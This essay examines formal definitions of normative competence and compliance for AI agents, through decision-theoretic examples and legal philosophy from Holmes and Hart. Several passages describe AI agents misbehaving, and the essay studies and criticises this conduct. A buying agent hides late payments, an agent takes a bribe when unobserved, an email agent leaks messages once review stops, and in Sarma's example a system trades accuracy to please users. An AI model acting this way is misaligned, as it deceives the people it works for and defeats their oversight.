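In general, for a gain g, a penalty k and a chance q that a violation is punished, the agent should act when its probability that the act is impermissible is below g/(qk). If the penalty is four times the gain, that threshold is 0.5 when the community punishes half the violations and 0.25 when it punishes them all. An agent that predicted labels very well but misjudged q would still get this choice wrong.

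With the same numbers, an informed agent would act only when the act was permissible and earn an average of 0.7 × 10 = 7. If violations are punished half the time, the uninformed agent earns 4, a shortfall of 3. If they are always punished, it refrains and earns nothing, a shortfall of 7. The shortfall is larger when the agent refrains because avoiding every violation also means giving up every permissible act.

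The definition leaves some choices to whoever applies it. ε is in units of payoff, so multiplying all the stakes by ten turns a shortfall of 3 into 30 without changing how well the agent understands the community. ε is also an average, if "with respect to μ" has its usual meaning. An agent could lose 500 in one community out of a hundred and add only 5 to its average shortfall, though people in that community might reasonably call it incompetent.

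The comparison with "an agent which knows" the norms is also ambiguous. The formula above uses the best possible informed agent, so a buying agent that understands every local custom but haggles badly will look normatively incompetent. Comparing the agent instead with a copy of itself that had been told the norms would separate knowledge of norms from skill at business. But an agent that ignored norms altogether would then score perfectly, since telling it the norms would make no difference.

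### When the only way to learn a rule is to break it

According to the essay, some values of ε are impossible for any agent to achieve. If an agent can learn a rule only by breaking it and being punished, even the best learner has to be punished at least once to learn it.

Suppose again that punishment is certain, but the same choice now comes up in every period, with a discount factor of 0.9. An agent that always refrains earns nothing. An agent that acts once learns the label. With probability 0.3 it loses 30 (the penalty of 40 less the gain of 10) and never acts again. With probability 0.7 it gains 10 in every period, for a discounted total of 100. On average this policy is worth 70 − 9 = 61. An informed agent would earn 70 on average, so the best learner falls short by 9, and no policy can bring ε below that.

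This also changes the advice from the one-off example, where the agent refrained because acting had an expected value of −2. When the choice recurs, a competent agent deliberately risks breaking a rule to see what happens. An agent that plans with a fixed belief would calculate −2 and refrain every time, so it would never learn that the act was probably fine.

*A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) has a comparable case, in which a robot cook has to find out which things in a kitchen are hot. With some learning methods, the robot may touch a hot stove several times before it stops. With better ones, it can learn never to touch a hot surface more than once, but it still gets burned the first time. The robot's mistake harms the robot, whereas the retailer's late payment harms the supplier, whether or not anyone punishes the retailer. The shortfall of 9 includes the supplier's loss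 only to the extent that it leads to a sanction.

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell expect the bound to be low in practice. They hypothesise that human normative orders share enough structure, including dense sets of rules and institutions whose labels are easy to read, for agents to become highly competent. If rules resemble one another across communities, an agent can learn about many of them from one punishment. Without such structure, a dense set of rules would increase the learner's losses, which would total 900 for a hundred unrelated rules like the one above.

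Agents can also learn norms by watching others. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents in a Markov game quickly picked up norms by observing experienced agents who already followed them. That study left sanctions for later work, but the competent choice depends on the chance and size of the penalty, and watching people comply teaches little about either. If everyone in a town avoids a tempting act, a newcomer can infer that it is probably impermissible, but never sees anyone punished for it.

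### Five capabilities

The essay lists what an agent would need in order to do well by this standard:

- feedback detection and attribution, which means noticing sanctions, including quiet ones such as fewer orders, and tracing them to the right act;
- counterfactual norm reasoning, or forecasting how people would label and punish acts the agent has not yet taken;
- normative meta-learning, or learning what sanctioning has in common across communities;
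- normative information seeking, which covers finding the relevant classification institutions and asking them when in doubt;
- principal-agent alignment, which includes telling deliberate challenges to a norm apart from accidental misalignment, and warning the principal (here the retailer) about the likely normative costs and benefits of a decision.

The first four correspond to parts of the Bayes-adaptive problem. Attribution is updating beliefs, forecasting is calculating R_θ, meta-learning supplies a good initial belief, and information seeking is a way to learn without a violation. The fifth has no obvious place in the formula. An agent could have a small ε while taking profitable risks with the retailer's reputation and never warning anyone.

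### Sanction regret

The essay measures compliance separately, by what it calls sanction regret. This is the number of sanctionable acts an agent commits beyond those it would commit under π*, with later acts discounted. If C is 1 for an impermissible act,

SR_θ(π_j) = E_π_j [Σ_t γ^t C(s_t, a_t)] − E_π* [Σ_t γ^t C(s_t, a_t)],

where a_t is the agent's own act at time t and everyone else follows π* in both cases. Punishment does not appear in the formula, so a violation that nobody notices counts in full.

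In the one-off example where the chance of punishment is 50%, the competent agent acts and has an expected sanction regret of 0.3. An agent that refrained would be more compliant, with a sanction regret of zero, but would earn 4 less on average.

For an ordinary member of the community, the conflict disappears once they know the norms, because in equilibrium they cannot gain by departing from π*. But according to the essay, AI systems may get around existing enforcement in unanticipated ways. Suppose an agent is so good at hiding late payments that its chance of punishment falls to 0.2. The expected penalty for paying late, when it is certain to be a violation, is then 8, less than the gain of 10. An agent that knew this and still paid on time would fall 2 short of the best payoff and count as slightly less competent. Strictly speaking, π* is no longer an equilibrium once such an agent joins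 the community. Competence under these formulas does not include compliance, though whether it should is a separate question.

Sanction regret counts each violation as 1, so a late payment weighs as much as a bribe. It also discounts later violations. If γ is 0.9, a violation ten periods from now counts about a third as much as one today. An agent that does nothing will usually score very well, unless the community also treats some failures to act, such as failing to shun an offender, as impermissible.

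### Three agents and four yardsticks

Accuracy, calibration, payoff and sanction regret can rank the same agents differently. Suppose there are 100 one-off acts, each worth 10 to the agent. Thirty of them are impermissible and carry a penalty of 40 if the community punishes them.

The uniform agent can't tell the acts apart and gives each a 0.3 probability of being impermissible. The other two agents are always certain. The lenient agent correctly labels all 70 permissible acts and 10 of the impermissible ones, but labels the other 20 permissible. The strict agent recognises all 30 impermissible acts but wrongly rejects 40 permissible ones. Each agent then acts whenever its own beliefs make it worthwhile.

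| Agent | Accuracy | Calibration error | Payoff if punishment is certain | Payoff if punishment is at even odds | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 70% | 0 | 0 | 400 | 0 if certain, 30 at even odds |
| Lenient | 80% | 0.20 | 100 | 500 | 20 |
| Strict | 60% | 0.40 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

An informed agent would earn 700 in either case and commit no violations, so the last column is also each agent's sanction regret. (Accuracy here treats any probability below one half as a label of "permissible".)

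If punishment is certain, the strict agent earns the most despite having the worst accuracy and calibration. If the odds of punishment are even, with the same labels and forecasts, it earns the least, and the agents rank in the same order by payoff as by accuracy.

The explanation is the size of the loss from each kind of mistake. Wrongly refraining always forgoes 10. Wrongly acting loses 10 on average if punishment is at even odds, but 30 if it is certain. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general result that ranking classifiers by accuracy amounts to ranking them by the losses from their errors only if both kinds of error lose the same amount, which for a buying agent would be a coincidence. The paper also found that accuracy was the most common measure for binary classifiers at two major machine-learning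 conferences in 2024, appearing in more than half of the relevant papers.

An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match frequencies. The uniform agent is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 30 per cent of the acts to which it gives a probability of 0.3 are impermissible. It is also nearly useless if punishment is certain. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) distinguishes losses due to miscalibration from "grouping loss", which arises when a forecaster gives the same probability to cases with different true chances. All of the uniform agent's losses are grouping loss.

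Calibration offers some protection. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) cites a result by Foster and Vohra that perfect calibration guarantees no "swap regret" to anyone who trusts the forecasts, meaning that they could not have done better by replacing one of their actions with another every time they took it. The strict agent has no such guarantee. At even odds, it would have earned 100 more by going ahead with all 70 acts it rejected. Still, a lower calibration error does not reliably mean better decisions. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) proves that for yes-or-no decisions like these, no mixture of possible error costs would make calibration error rank forecasters by the value of their decisions.

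A developer who doesn't know in advance how often a community punishes can use the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. Flores and colleagues describe it as the average loss from errors over every possible ratio between the losses from the two mistakes. The lenient agent scores 0.20, the uniform agent 0.21 and the strict agent 0.40, where lower is better. But Schneider and colleagues object that giving every ratio equal weight rarely suits a real decision. Flores and colleagues therefore propose averaging only over the plausible ratios. If the chance of punishment is known to lie between one half and certainty, the threshold for acting lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Averaged evenly over that range, the lenient agent still does best, but the strict agent now does better than the uniform one.

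Experiments so far have used simpler measures than ε. Wynn and colleagues report how often a newcomer's messages follow a hidden norm and how much more accurate its answers become once the others share their reasoning. They also ran a control in which the others shared their reasoning whether or not the newcomer followed the norm. The gap in the newcomer's accuracy between the two conditions is the closest their experiment comes to measuring how far it falls short of a fully informed agent.

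## What the definition leaves out on purpose

An agent could come close to the best possible payoff in every community it entered without accepting any of the rules it learned there. It might break them whenever that benefited it, and it would never have to ask whether they were just. Hadfield and her co-authors deliberately leave acceptance and justice out of the definition of competence, and they treat the motive to obey as a separate property, compliance. Legal philosophers have argued about similar omissions for more than a century, since an American judge proposed that lawyers think of law as a set of forecasts.

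### Holmes's bad man

The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in *The Path of the Law* (1897) that people pay lawyers because judges command the power of the state and clients want to know when they risk having it used against them. He concluded that the object of legal study is prediction. He defined law as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact" and a legal duty as a prediction that someone who does or omits certain things will suffer for it by judgment of a court.

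Holmes asked his audience to look at the law as a bad man would, to keep it separate from morality. The bad man cares nothing for his neighbours' ethical rules, but he doesn't want to pay money or go to jail. A fine and a tax of the same amount are the same to him. Someone who takes land under a statute that allows it must pay the owner its fair value, and so must someone who wrongfully takes property and can't give it back. Holmes asked what the law adds by calling one taking right and the other wrong. He likewise said that the duty to keep a contract means only that you must pay damages if you don't.

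On this view, the retailer in the earlier examples can pay its supplier on time or pay later with whatever a court adds. A buying agent that always picked the cheaper option would have understood contract law just as Holmes described it.

Holmes denied that this was cynicism. He called the law a deposit of a people's moral life and used the bad man as a device for studying law as a business. Luban (1997), in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer*, warns that later generations read their own theories into the lecture, and that Holmes's taste for radical rhetoric led him to overstate the conclusions he meant to establish. The safest reading is that a client wants a forecast from a lawyer, which leaves open what else law might be.

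In Hadfield and Weingast's version of the bad man's problem, traders forecast how other traders will respond as well as what an institution will decide. Hadfield and Weingast also separate the label from the penalty, which suggests how a fine differs from a tax. Holmes thought that calling an act wrong could matter to the bad man only if the law attached some further disadvantage to it, and he could think of only two minor ones. In the boycott game the further disadvantage is large, because the label "wrongful" brings both buyers into the boycott. A retailer fined for cheating may lose some suppliers that it would keep if it paid the same amount in import tax.

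An agent that predicts a boycott can treat it as one more disadvantage to weigh, as it does in the formal definition. The ideally competent agent is therefore still Holmes's "bad man", who cares about rules only because of what will happen to him if he breaks them, but it is better at predicting how its neighbours will react.

### Hart's reply

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known answer to Holmes in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart argued that a forecaster misses what rules mean to the people who accept them. He called the attitude of acceptance the internal point of view.

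Shapiro, in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006), explains accepting a rule by what people do. Suppose a congregation has a rule that men must take off their hats in church. A man who accepts it intends to take off his own hat. He criticises men who keep theirs on, using words like "ought" and "wrong", and doesn't object when other people criticise them. A visitor who does none of this can still truthfully report that the congregation has the rule.

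Someone who accepts the rule sees a hat in church as a reason for criticism, while the bad man sees it only as a sign that criticism may follow. Hart thought prediction theories left out the attitude of the person who accepts the rule altogether. They also overlooked what he called the "puzzled man", who is willing to do what the law requires if someone tells him what it is.

The objection is strongest for a judge. In a 2007 lecture, the legal philosopher John Finnis quoted Hart's remark that when a judge calls a rule valid, that statement is "part of the reason for his decision" and not a prediction of it. A judge who is unsure how to rule would get no help from a prediction of his own ruling. Someone has to use the rule as a reason before the bad man has anything to predict. Hart concluded that everyone else might obey out of fear, but a legal system cannot exist unless its officials accept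 the standards that settle what counts as law.

The boycott game shows that order is possible without acceptance among the people who trade and punish, because its buyers punish wrongs done to each other out of self-interest. But the equations do not include the institution that issues the labels. Someone there has to decide whether a two-day delay is wrongful, and cannot do it by predicting the answer. The game therefore does not address Hart's claim about officials.

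As Shapiro stresses, Hart's idea of acceptance also doesn't require moral approval. People may accept rules out of long-term self-interest, habit or a wish to do as others do, and a judge may apply the law just to collect a salary. Some may accept rules they know are morally objectionable.

Buyer A in the boycott game comes fairly close to this. A punishes breaches of the common logic and doesn't object when B does the same, but A lacks a settled commitment. A would skip a boycott if B wouldn't notice, whereas someone who accepted the rule would still see a reason to take part.

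### Observers and participants

In their 2011 draft, Hadfield and Weingast say they are not doing moral theory or any normative theorising. They take an external perspective and ask how law organises a society and what makes it appear or collapse. They credit Hart with starting a similar project, because he treated valid law as a matter of social fact and connected its emergence with the growing complexity of societies. This aim gives them a good reason to assume only self-interest. If they assumed that traders already wanted to obey, they would be assuming much of the order they set out to explain.

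Shapiro points out that "external" can refer to two different attitudes. A scholar describing a community's rules is external because the scholar isn't deciding how to act under them. The bad man is deciding how to act, but he is external because he doesn't accept the rules. Hart took the scholar's external attitude when he wrote about law.

Hadfield and Weingast's defence works for scholars, but it doesn't justify building an agent with the bad man's attitude, since the agent has to live among the people whose rules it has worked out. The 2026 essay on AI and democracy offers a different argument for building such an agent, which is that the framework assumes only that agents pursue their own goals, not that they have specifically human traits, so it can be applied to newcomers who may feel no guilt or loyalty. This is a good reason to begin with self-interested agents, because a community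 that could cope with them could cope with better ones too, but a weaker reason to stop there if developers can build agents that do more than calculate penalties.

### Why a forecast does not make an agent comply

In one of the essay's examples, a supplier who has been delivering late offers to send money to the AI agent's own cryptocurrency wallet to win a new contract. A competent agent will recognise that the community would call this a bribe, and it will have a good estimate of the chance that anyone finds out. If that chance is tiny and the agent has some use for the money, its knowledge gives it no reason to refuse.

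This is why Hadfield and her co-authors add compliance. The objection that prediction supplies no motive therefore doesn't refute the 2026 version. It also has little force against *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018). In that paper, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield wanted models of human rule systems that would let agents make reliable predictions about rules, but they never suggested that such predictions would make an agent obey. The objection counts against anyone who treats good prediction as sufficient for good behaviour.

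The terminology is not yet settled. Wynn and colleagues include compliance in their definition of competence, which is the capacity to discern a group's order and adhere to it. There is also evidence of the reverse of the bribe case, compliance without much competence. Li and colleagues found that strong models largely follow norms once someone states them but struggle to infer them. Those models are closer to Hart's puzzled man, who is willing to do what is required if someone tells him what it is, than to Holmes's bad man.

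Compliance, as the essay formalises it, falls short of acceptance. The essay describes compliance as voluntary and even principled, but its measure, sanction regret, counts only forbidden acts. An agent whose software blocks every payment to an unknown wallet gets the same score for refusing to pay a bribe as an agent that treats bribery as wrong. Neither has to criticise others for taking bribes unless the community punishes silence.

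*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes the possible advantages of AI agents that fully accept the law. An agent with this internal point of view would, at least in theory, obey without sanctions, such as confiscating its assets, banning it from certain activities, or modifying or destroying it, which would be hard to design. It might also respect the purpose of a law and not only its wording. Sanction regret would not measure that second advantage, because an act that defeats a rule's purpose adds no regret if it is labeled "acceptable".

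Requiring reliable compliance is an intermediate position between counting violations and requiring acceptance. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) ask whether an AI system without feelings could count as a person in John Rawls's political philosophy. Rawls wanted citizens to act from principles of justice and not merely in accordance with them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar take his main concern to be reliability, since people who cooperate only while it suits them will defect when the balance of power changes, and committed citizens won't. A reliable buying agent would pay the court judgment whether the supplier was helpless or indispensable.

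Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think current systems have the capacities Rawls required, but they expect this sort of commitment to be easier to test in machines than in people. Researchers can put the same system in a strong position and then a weak one and compare its choices. They may also be able to look inside it to see whether its principles affect its decisions.

### Whether anyone can check

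In *Norms at a Price*, Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) doubt that such tests can establish much. Developers train models by scoring their conduct, and they can only score what they observe. Suppose a company tells an email agent never to disclose private messages. One version of the agent always obeys. Another obeys while someone reviews its traffic, but leaks a few messages to rescue a stalled negotiation once the review stops. Both versions produce the same training record. Disguising the test doesn't solve the problem, because someone still scores the agent's conduct in it.

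Baum and colleagues add that repeated training makes the problem worse. Developers find failures, retrain the model to remove them and release it again, so the failures most likely to remain are those nobody detected. A norm learned this way works like a penalty that applies only when someone notices the violation.

The argument about training records shows convincingly that observed conduct alone can't certify unconditional compliance, but it doesn't show that models will learn to comply only when watched. Baum and colleagues leave that question open, saying that training might favour the simpler policy of complying without checking whether anyone is watching, or one that uses the model's existing ability to read its situation. Tests like those that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest are therefore useful for catching unreliable agents, but passing them doesn't prove that an agent complies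 unconditionally.

This criticism applies directly to the formal definition, which deliberately describes a competent agent as one that weighs the penalty for breaking a norm against the benefit. Compliance is supposed to correct for this, but developers face the same problem again if they train agents to comply by scoring them.

Baum and colleagues would rather make the worst acts impossible than look for a deeper kind of acceptance. They argue that nobody could verify such acceptance, and that relying on it would leave the final decision to a machine exactly when nobody is watching. They compare their approach to how societies require companies to have compliance departments that are independent of the profit motive. In the bribery case, the retailer could prevent its agent from receiving money.

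That remedy works for acts that somebody can list in advance. Baum and colleagues concede that other norms need case-by-case interpretation and may require something like a good disposition. Most of the cases that led Hadfield and her co-authors to prediction involve norms of this second kind. No filter can determine how long a retailer may decently delay a payment, or whether an official's complaint about a supplier is a respectable reason to drop the supplier.

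Sarma (2026) makes a more sweeping criticism in *Agency and Architectural Limits*. According to Sarma, an agent is governed by norms only if it treats some acts as forbidden, however much it would gain from them, and stops when it is about to commit one. Optimisers can't do this because they put everything on a single scale. If accuracy is worth 100 points to a system and pleasing the user is worth 101, it will give up accuracy to please the user. Training a model to refuse harmful requests only changes how much each consideration counts. Sarma concludes that language models trained on human feedback imitate norm-following, and that larger models will only imitate it better.

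The ideal agent in the formal definition fits this description well. If an act is certain to bring a penalty of 40, that agent will refuse it for a gain of 10 and commit it for a gain of 50. Real language models fit it less well. Training adjusts a network so that its answers tend to score highly, but the trained network doesn't calculate a score for every possible answer and choose the highest. It may have learned something closer to a fixed prohibition, but we can't tell from the training method alone.

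Sarma also acknowledges that outside observers can find that a system lacks the capacity to be governed by norms but can't confirm that it has it, even when the system is a human being. This helps the case for leaving acceptance out of the definition. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar make a related point by citing Kant's remark that people can't be certain even of their own motives. Human societies have managed without such certainty, and the boycott game suggests that self-interested traders could maintain an order even if none of them accepted its norms.

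But the traders in that game can see every delivery and every boycott. An AI agent that can hide its conduct weakens the threat that kept the seller honest. An agent's motives may not matter much when other people can see and punish what it does, but when they can't, the community has to rely on the agent to comply, and nobody can easily check whether it does.

### A community that punishes rescuers

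Holmes remarked that wrong statutes are enforced, and that people would disagree about which ones were wrong. The definition of competence likewise applies to any stable set of labels, whether or not the labels are right.

The 2026 essay does this for a political reason. It opposes letting AI agents take over the people's power to decide their own norms, and it doesn't treat agents as citizens with political views to express. If a buying agent ignored local standards whenever they conflicted with its developer's morality, a technology company would be making rules for communities that never chose it. This is a serious worry because people disagree about justice.

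The drawback of neutrality is clearest in an extreme case, such as a town whose government is persecuting a minority. The police arrest anyone who shelters members of the minority, and neighbours refuse to deal with anyone they suspect of doing so. A landlord uses an AI agent to let rooms, and a family with false papers applies for one.

An agent that only predicts labels will correctly predict "punishable". A competent agent will weigh the rent against the risk, so it might let the room if discovery were unlikely. A fully compliant agent will turn the family away even if it is sure nobody would find out. If the town also expects people to shun suspected rescuers, an agent that takes part in punishment will shun them too. Compliance protects people from an unscrupulous agent in a decent community, but here it makes the agent more dangerous to the family.

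One reply is that knowing a rule is different from endorsing it, and that prediction can help rescuers as well as persecutors. A landlord who wanted to hide the family would need to know what the police look for and which neighbours inform on people.

Hart defended a similar separation after the Second World War. Gustav Radbruch, a German legal philosopher, had blamed the attitude that "law is law" for helping make Nazi crimes possible. According to INFLIBNET's teaching text *Hart and his Critics*, Hart answered that Radbruch had confused the statement that something is a rule with the statement that people must obey it. In Hart's view, some laws may be valid and still "too evil to be obeyed". In the same way, an agent could truthfully tell the landlord that the town punishes sheltering without saying what the landlord should do.

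This reply works for the narrow version of the definition, in which competence means only predicting labels. It doesn't extend to compliance, because a compliant agent obeys the labels, and someone must first decide whether the community deserves that obedience.

Hadfield and her co-authors seem to have democracies in mind, where the institution that issues the labels respects everyone's equal worth and answers to the people it governs. They want agents to predict the classifications of "appropriate" institutions, and in one passage they put the word "fair" in brackets before "punishment". But nothing in the formulas corresponds to either word. In practice, whoever decides where to use the agent has to judge whether the community's institutions are just.

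Limiting agents to democracies would remove the worst cases, but others would remain. An elected Congress passed the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, which punished people for harbouring those who had escaped slavery. The essay says that a competent agent should be able to tell a deliberate challenge to a norm from an accident, which leaves some room for dissent. But it doesn't explain when dissent is justified, and a deliberate challenge counts toward sanction regret like any other violation.

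### Smith's impartial spectator

The essay also uses Adam Smith's impartial spectator as a model for what AI agents need, which might seem to answer the objection about justice. Smith held that moral people judge their own conduct by imagining how an impartial and well-informed spectator would see it. They want to avoid deserving blame as well as receiving it, and Smith wrote that an act nobody blames may still be "the natural and proper object of blame".

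The spectator doesn't fit the narrow version, which concerns the labels a community actually applies. How well it fits the fuller version depends on why nobody blames the act. If nobody knows about the act, as when an agent secretly takes a bribe, the spectator applies the community's own standards with full information. This is close to compliance, and according to the essay, sanction regret loosely captures the spectator's view by judging conduct as a fully informed observer would.

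But people may also know all about an act and see nothing wrong with it. A spectator who condemned it anyway would be correcting the community's standards. The informed observer in the formal definition could not do this, since it has no labels other than the community's to judge by.

A spectator who applies the town's standards would blame the landlord for hiding the family, while one who could see past those standards would probably blame the neighbours. The essay describes Smith's spectator as judging conduct against the standards of the community, so the first kind appears to be the one intended. A spectator of that kind addresses the problem of secret wrongdoing but not the problem of unjust labels.

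Hart faced a comparable objection because he explained rules by the social practices of a group. According to *Practice and Theory in The Concept of Law*, critics argued that people can have duties that their practices don't reflect, such as obligations to future generations. An agent that learned only what its community punishes would miss these duties. Future generations can't punish a retailer by refusing to trade with it, and people alive today may be unwilling to do so for them.

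### Grasping the values behind a norm

*Full-Stack Alignment* proposes agents that understand why people hold the norms they do. It is better understood as an attempt to add what predicting labels leaves out than as an attack on Hadfield's work, because its main targets are methods that represent values as preferences or as loose text. Atrisha Sarkar, who led the 2024 paper on finding authoritative institutions, is one of its core contributors, and it thanks Hadfield for comments.

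The paper argues that a model that stores only preferences will treat a society's rejection of slavery as an arbitrary change of taste, because it has no record of the reasons. An agent that only predicts labels has the same limitation, since it would update its forecasts in the same way whether a society abolished slavery or brought it back. The paper suggests that agents could recognise moral progress by checking, for example, whether a new value corrects an error or omission in an old one.

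Their example of a failure is an AI moderator that enforces a rule against slurs by banning members of a minority who have reclaimed one as a term of pride. This doesn't clearly count against prediction. If the platform's users accept the reclaimed word, a moderator that predicts their judgments well would leave the post alone. The two approaches give different answers only if most users would punish the word and the minority has a good case against punishing it.

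In such a conflict, the paper proposes that the agent ask what rule the people concerned could justify to one another. Asking this would also lead to a better answer in the persecuting town, provided the family counts among the people concerned. The agent would still have to make predictions, though. It might simulate a bargain and forecast what people would agree to. Neighbours may soon correct an agent that misjudges what they will punish, but because the bargain never takes place, an agent that misjudges what everyone would have agreed to may never find out.

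## Why the definition appeals to machine-learning engineers

Engineers can check a forecast of what a court or trade association will decide against the actual decision, but they can't check a forecast of an imaginary bargain this way. The forecast also has a familiar mathematical form. In their 2011 draft, Hadfield and Weingast define a logic as a function that takes a list of facts about a delivery and returns the label "wrongful" or "not wrongful". Learning such a function from examples is called binary classification, one of the most common tasks in machine learning.

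### From decisions to a training set

Suppose an engineer wants a model to forecast how a trade association will judge late payments. The input x describes a payment: its size, how many days overdue it was, whether a court had ordered it. The label y is 1 if the association called the delay punishable and 0 if it didn't. The model f turns each description into a probability that the label is 1, and training adjusts f to make its average disagreement with the association's n past decisions as small as possible:

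L(f) = −(1/n) Σ_i [y_i log f(x_i) + (1 − y_i) log(1 − f(x_i))].

If the model forecasts a 0.9 probability that the association called the delay punishable, the loss is 0.11 if it did and 2.30 if it didn't, so confident mistakes add the most loss. The engineer keeps some decisions out of the training set and scores the model on those, to test whether it can classify new payments.

This training loss makes the forecasts accurate. A second, built-in loss, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed as a substitute for shame, makes a robot act on them. Sarkar and colleagues rely on both when they argue that an agent that seeks to avoid criticism comes closer to the community's values as it gets better at predicting what others will criticise.

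### What the translation offers

Hadfield, Leibo and colleagues (2024) presented the idea to engineers in similar terms in *Cross Disciplinary Insights Into Alignment in Humans and Machines*, a tutorial at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They proposed "institution-compatible" AI, which is optimised to match the decisions of institutions. For content moderation, their example, they preferred a system trained on the decisions of a body with a legitimate process to one that follows a single person's preferences or an aggregate of everyone's.

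The definition relieves engineers of choosing values, a job they have sometimes done badly. The tutorial cited a review by Knox and colleagues of researchers' reward functions for self-driving cars. In nine of the papers, the reviewers could work out how much crash risk the reward function allowed, and none of the nine required safer driving than that of a legally drunk American teenager. In the talk *Alignment is social*, Hadfield added a political reason for leaving the values to others, calling it "fundamentally undemocratic" for researchers to pick good values and put them into a system.

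Court archives also already contain many labels. Ukraine's public register alone holds more than 100 million court documents. These archives have flaws as training data, but an engineer can start work without paying anyone to label cases.

The definition also appeals to engineers because the source of the labels can be replaceable. In an experiment that Hadfield and colleagues described at the tutorial, seven simulated agents pick apples and can punish one another, and an "altar" displays which patches are off limits. An agent loses 10 points each time it punishes another and gains 20 if the target was picking from a forbidden patch. Compared with agents who had to work out a hidden rule, agents with an altar punished correctly more often, punished wrongly less often and collected more apples. The researchers wanted agents to learn to punish whatever the altar forbids, so that changing the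 rule would only require changing the altar. They left open whether agents could do the same in a new environment.

The experiment also shows why engineers can measure progress. They can easily count correct and incorrect punishments, but there is no agreed way to measure how just an agent is.

### Choices that remain with the engineer

An engineer who leaves the values to an institution still has to pick the institution. Each person belongs to many groups, such as a workplace, a religion and a city, each with its own labels for conduct, as the 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute points out. American law lets a religious group shun members who dress immodestly but doesn't let it break federal anti-discrimination law. A buying agent trained on a congregation's decisions might learn to avoid a supplier because of the owner's clothes, while one trained on court decisions would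 not. Both could score 95 per cent on their own test sets, so the retailer couldn't use those scores to choose between them.

*Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) covers about 60 subreddits, the communities on Reddit that set their own rules. It found that models consistently predicted moderators' decisions better when they had information about the particular subreddit. It also found that the official rules often don't reveal the criteria moderators actually apply, which is good evidence for learning from decisions instead of from written rules. But the findings also mean that an engineer has no general "acceptable on Reddit" label to predict.

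The engineer also decides how to describe the conduct. Hadfield and Weingast list facts that might matter to a delivery, including the buyer's use for the goods, the history of the relationship and the insurance terms. A dataset will contain only some of these. If it leaves out how much stock a manufacturer keeps, a ruinous two-day delay and a harmless one will look identical. In Li and colleagues' test environment, some norms depend only on an agent's own moves and history, while others concern its behaviour relative to other agents. A model whose input omits the other agents could not learn the second kind, however many examples it was trained on.

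The wording of the prompt can change a model's score. *The Gray Area* (2026) asked language models to approve or remove Reddit comments, given the subreddit's description and rules. It tried 11 wordings of the prompt and found that the wording mattered less for larger models.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay proposes that citizens' assemblies, juries and similar bodies should produce the labeled training examples, and that democratic procedures, not AI developers, should determine who sits on them. If such bodies existed, engineers would no longer have to make the most political choice, but someone would still have to decide what to include in each case description.

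### The formalism trap

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and four co-authors used the term "formalism trap" for what they saw as a mistake in computer scientists' attempts to define fairness by a formula. Fairness depends partly on procedure and context, and people can contest what it requires, so a formula that captures only the outcome leaves out much of what the word means.

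A label of 0 or 1 can leave out how a ruling was reached. Suppose a trade association rules against two retailers, one after a full hearing and the other without letting it reply. Both cases enter the training set as "punishable", and a model fitted to them gives the two rulings equal weight. A retailer can also offer an adjudicator a reason nobody had considered, but that reason can't change a fixed model's prediction unless the model's input can include it.

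Hadfield and Weingast avoided this trap. They wrote that a logic is an institution and not "a disembodied classification scheme", because its results depend on things like what counts as evidence and who may present an argument. Hadfield likewise describes normative reasoning as a social exchange of reasons with its own standards. Law students, for example, learn that they must either make an argument consistent with earlier judgments or justify departing from them.

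Yet the same talk defines normative reasoning as reasoning to predict a classification, and it describes plans to train models on a dataset of better and worse reasoning. This would teach models some of the procedure, which is better than training them on verdicts alone. But the quality of an argument would become another label, so someone would have to decide which arguments count as good.

### What a score measures

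Researchers who study AI benchmarks have a related worry about construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles, warns that a high score on a test with low construct validity may be irrelevant or even misleading. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report a benchmark result as though it were the ability itself.

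*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts two established checks to 56 benchmarks. Convergent validity requires a test's results to agree with those of other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity requires them to differ from the results of tests of other abilities. A court-prediction benchmark used to test normative competence would do badly on the second check if it merely ranked models by how well they read long documents.

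Research on predicting court decisions has a more basic problem. Most of it uses text that judges wrote after deciding. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, studied 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. Their models read a short summary of the facts (about 80 word fragments on average) and a phrase such as "discrimination due to age", then predicted whether the claim would win, lose or end some other way.

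The summaries were supposed to leave out the result, but experts found clues to it in about a quarter of the test claims, and the models did better on those. Watson and colleagues then trained a simple model on nothing but 200 three-word phrases that seemed to reveal the outcome, such as "respondents failed to". It outperformed PhD students specialising in employment law who had read the same summaries. A high score on this task can therefore come from recognising how a judge writes after reaching a conclusion, which doesn't help an employer who wants to know whether a dismissal would be lawful.

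When the team removed the 200 phrases and retrained the models, performance barely fell, and they conclude that the models can also find real predictive signals. That seems plausible, though some clues probably survived. A language model had drawn up the list of phrases, and a law professor who checked a sample of 30 agreed with it on only 53 per cent. Watson and colleagues also cite an earlier study of the European Court of Human Rights, in which performance dropped when models had only documents from before the judgment. Those documents may also have lacked facts that the court later used, so leaked clues may not explain the whole drop.

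### More than a dataset

Hadfield and Weingast had another reason to doubt that past decisions are enough. They wrote that a common logic is unlikely to be "(just) a dataset collecting classifications already reached by the logic". It also needs what they called placeholders for circumstances nobody has imagined yet.

The just-in-time manufacturer in the boycott game is such a case. If it is the first firm in its market to work with almost no stock, no earlier decision covers its situation.

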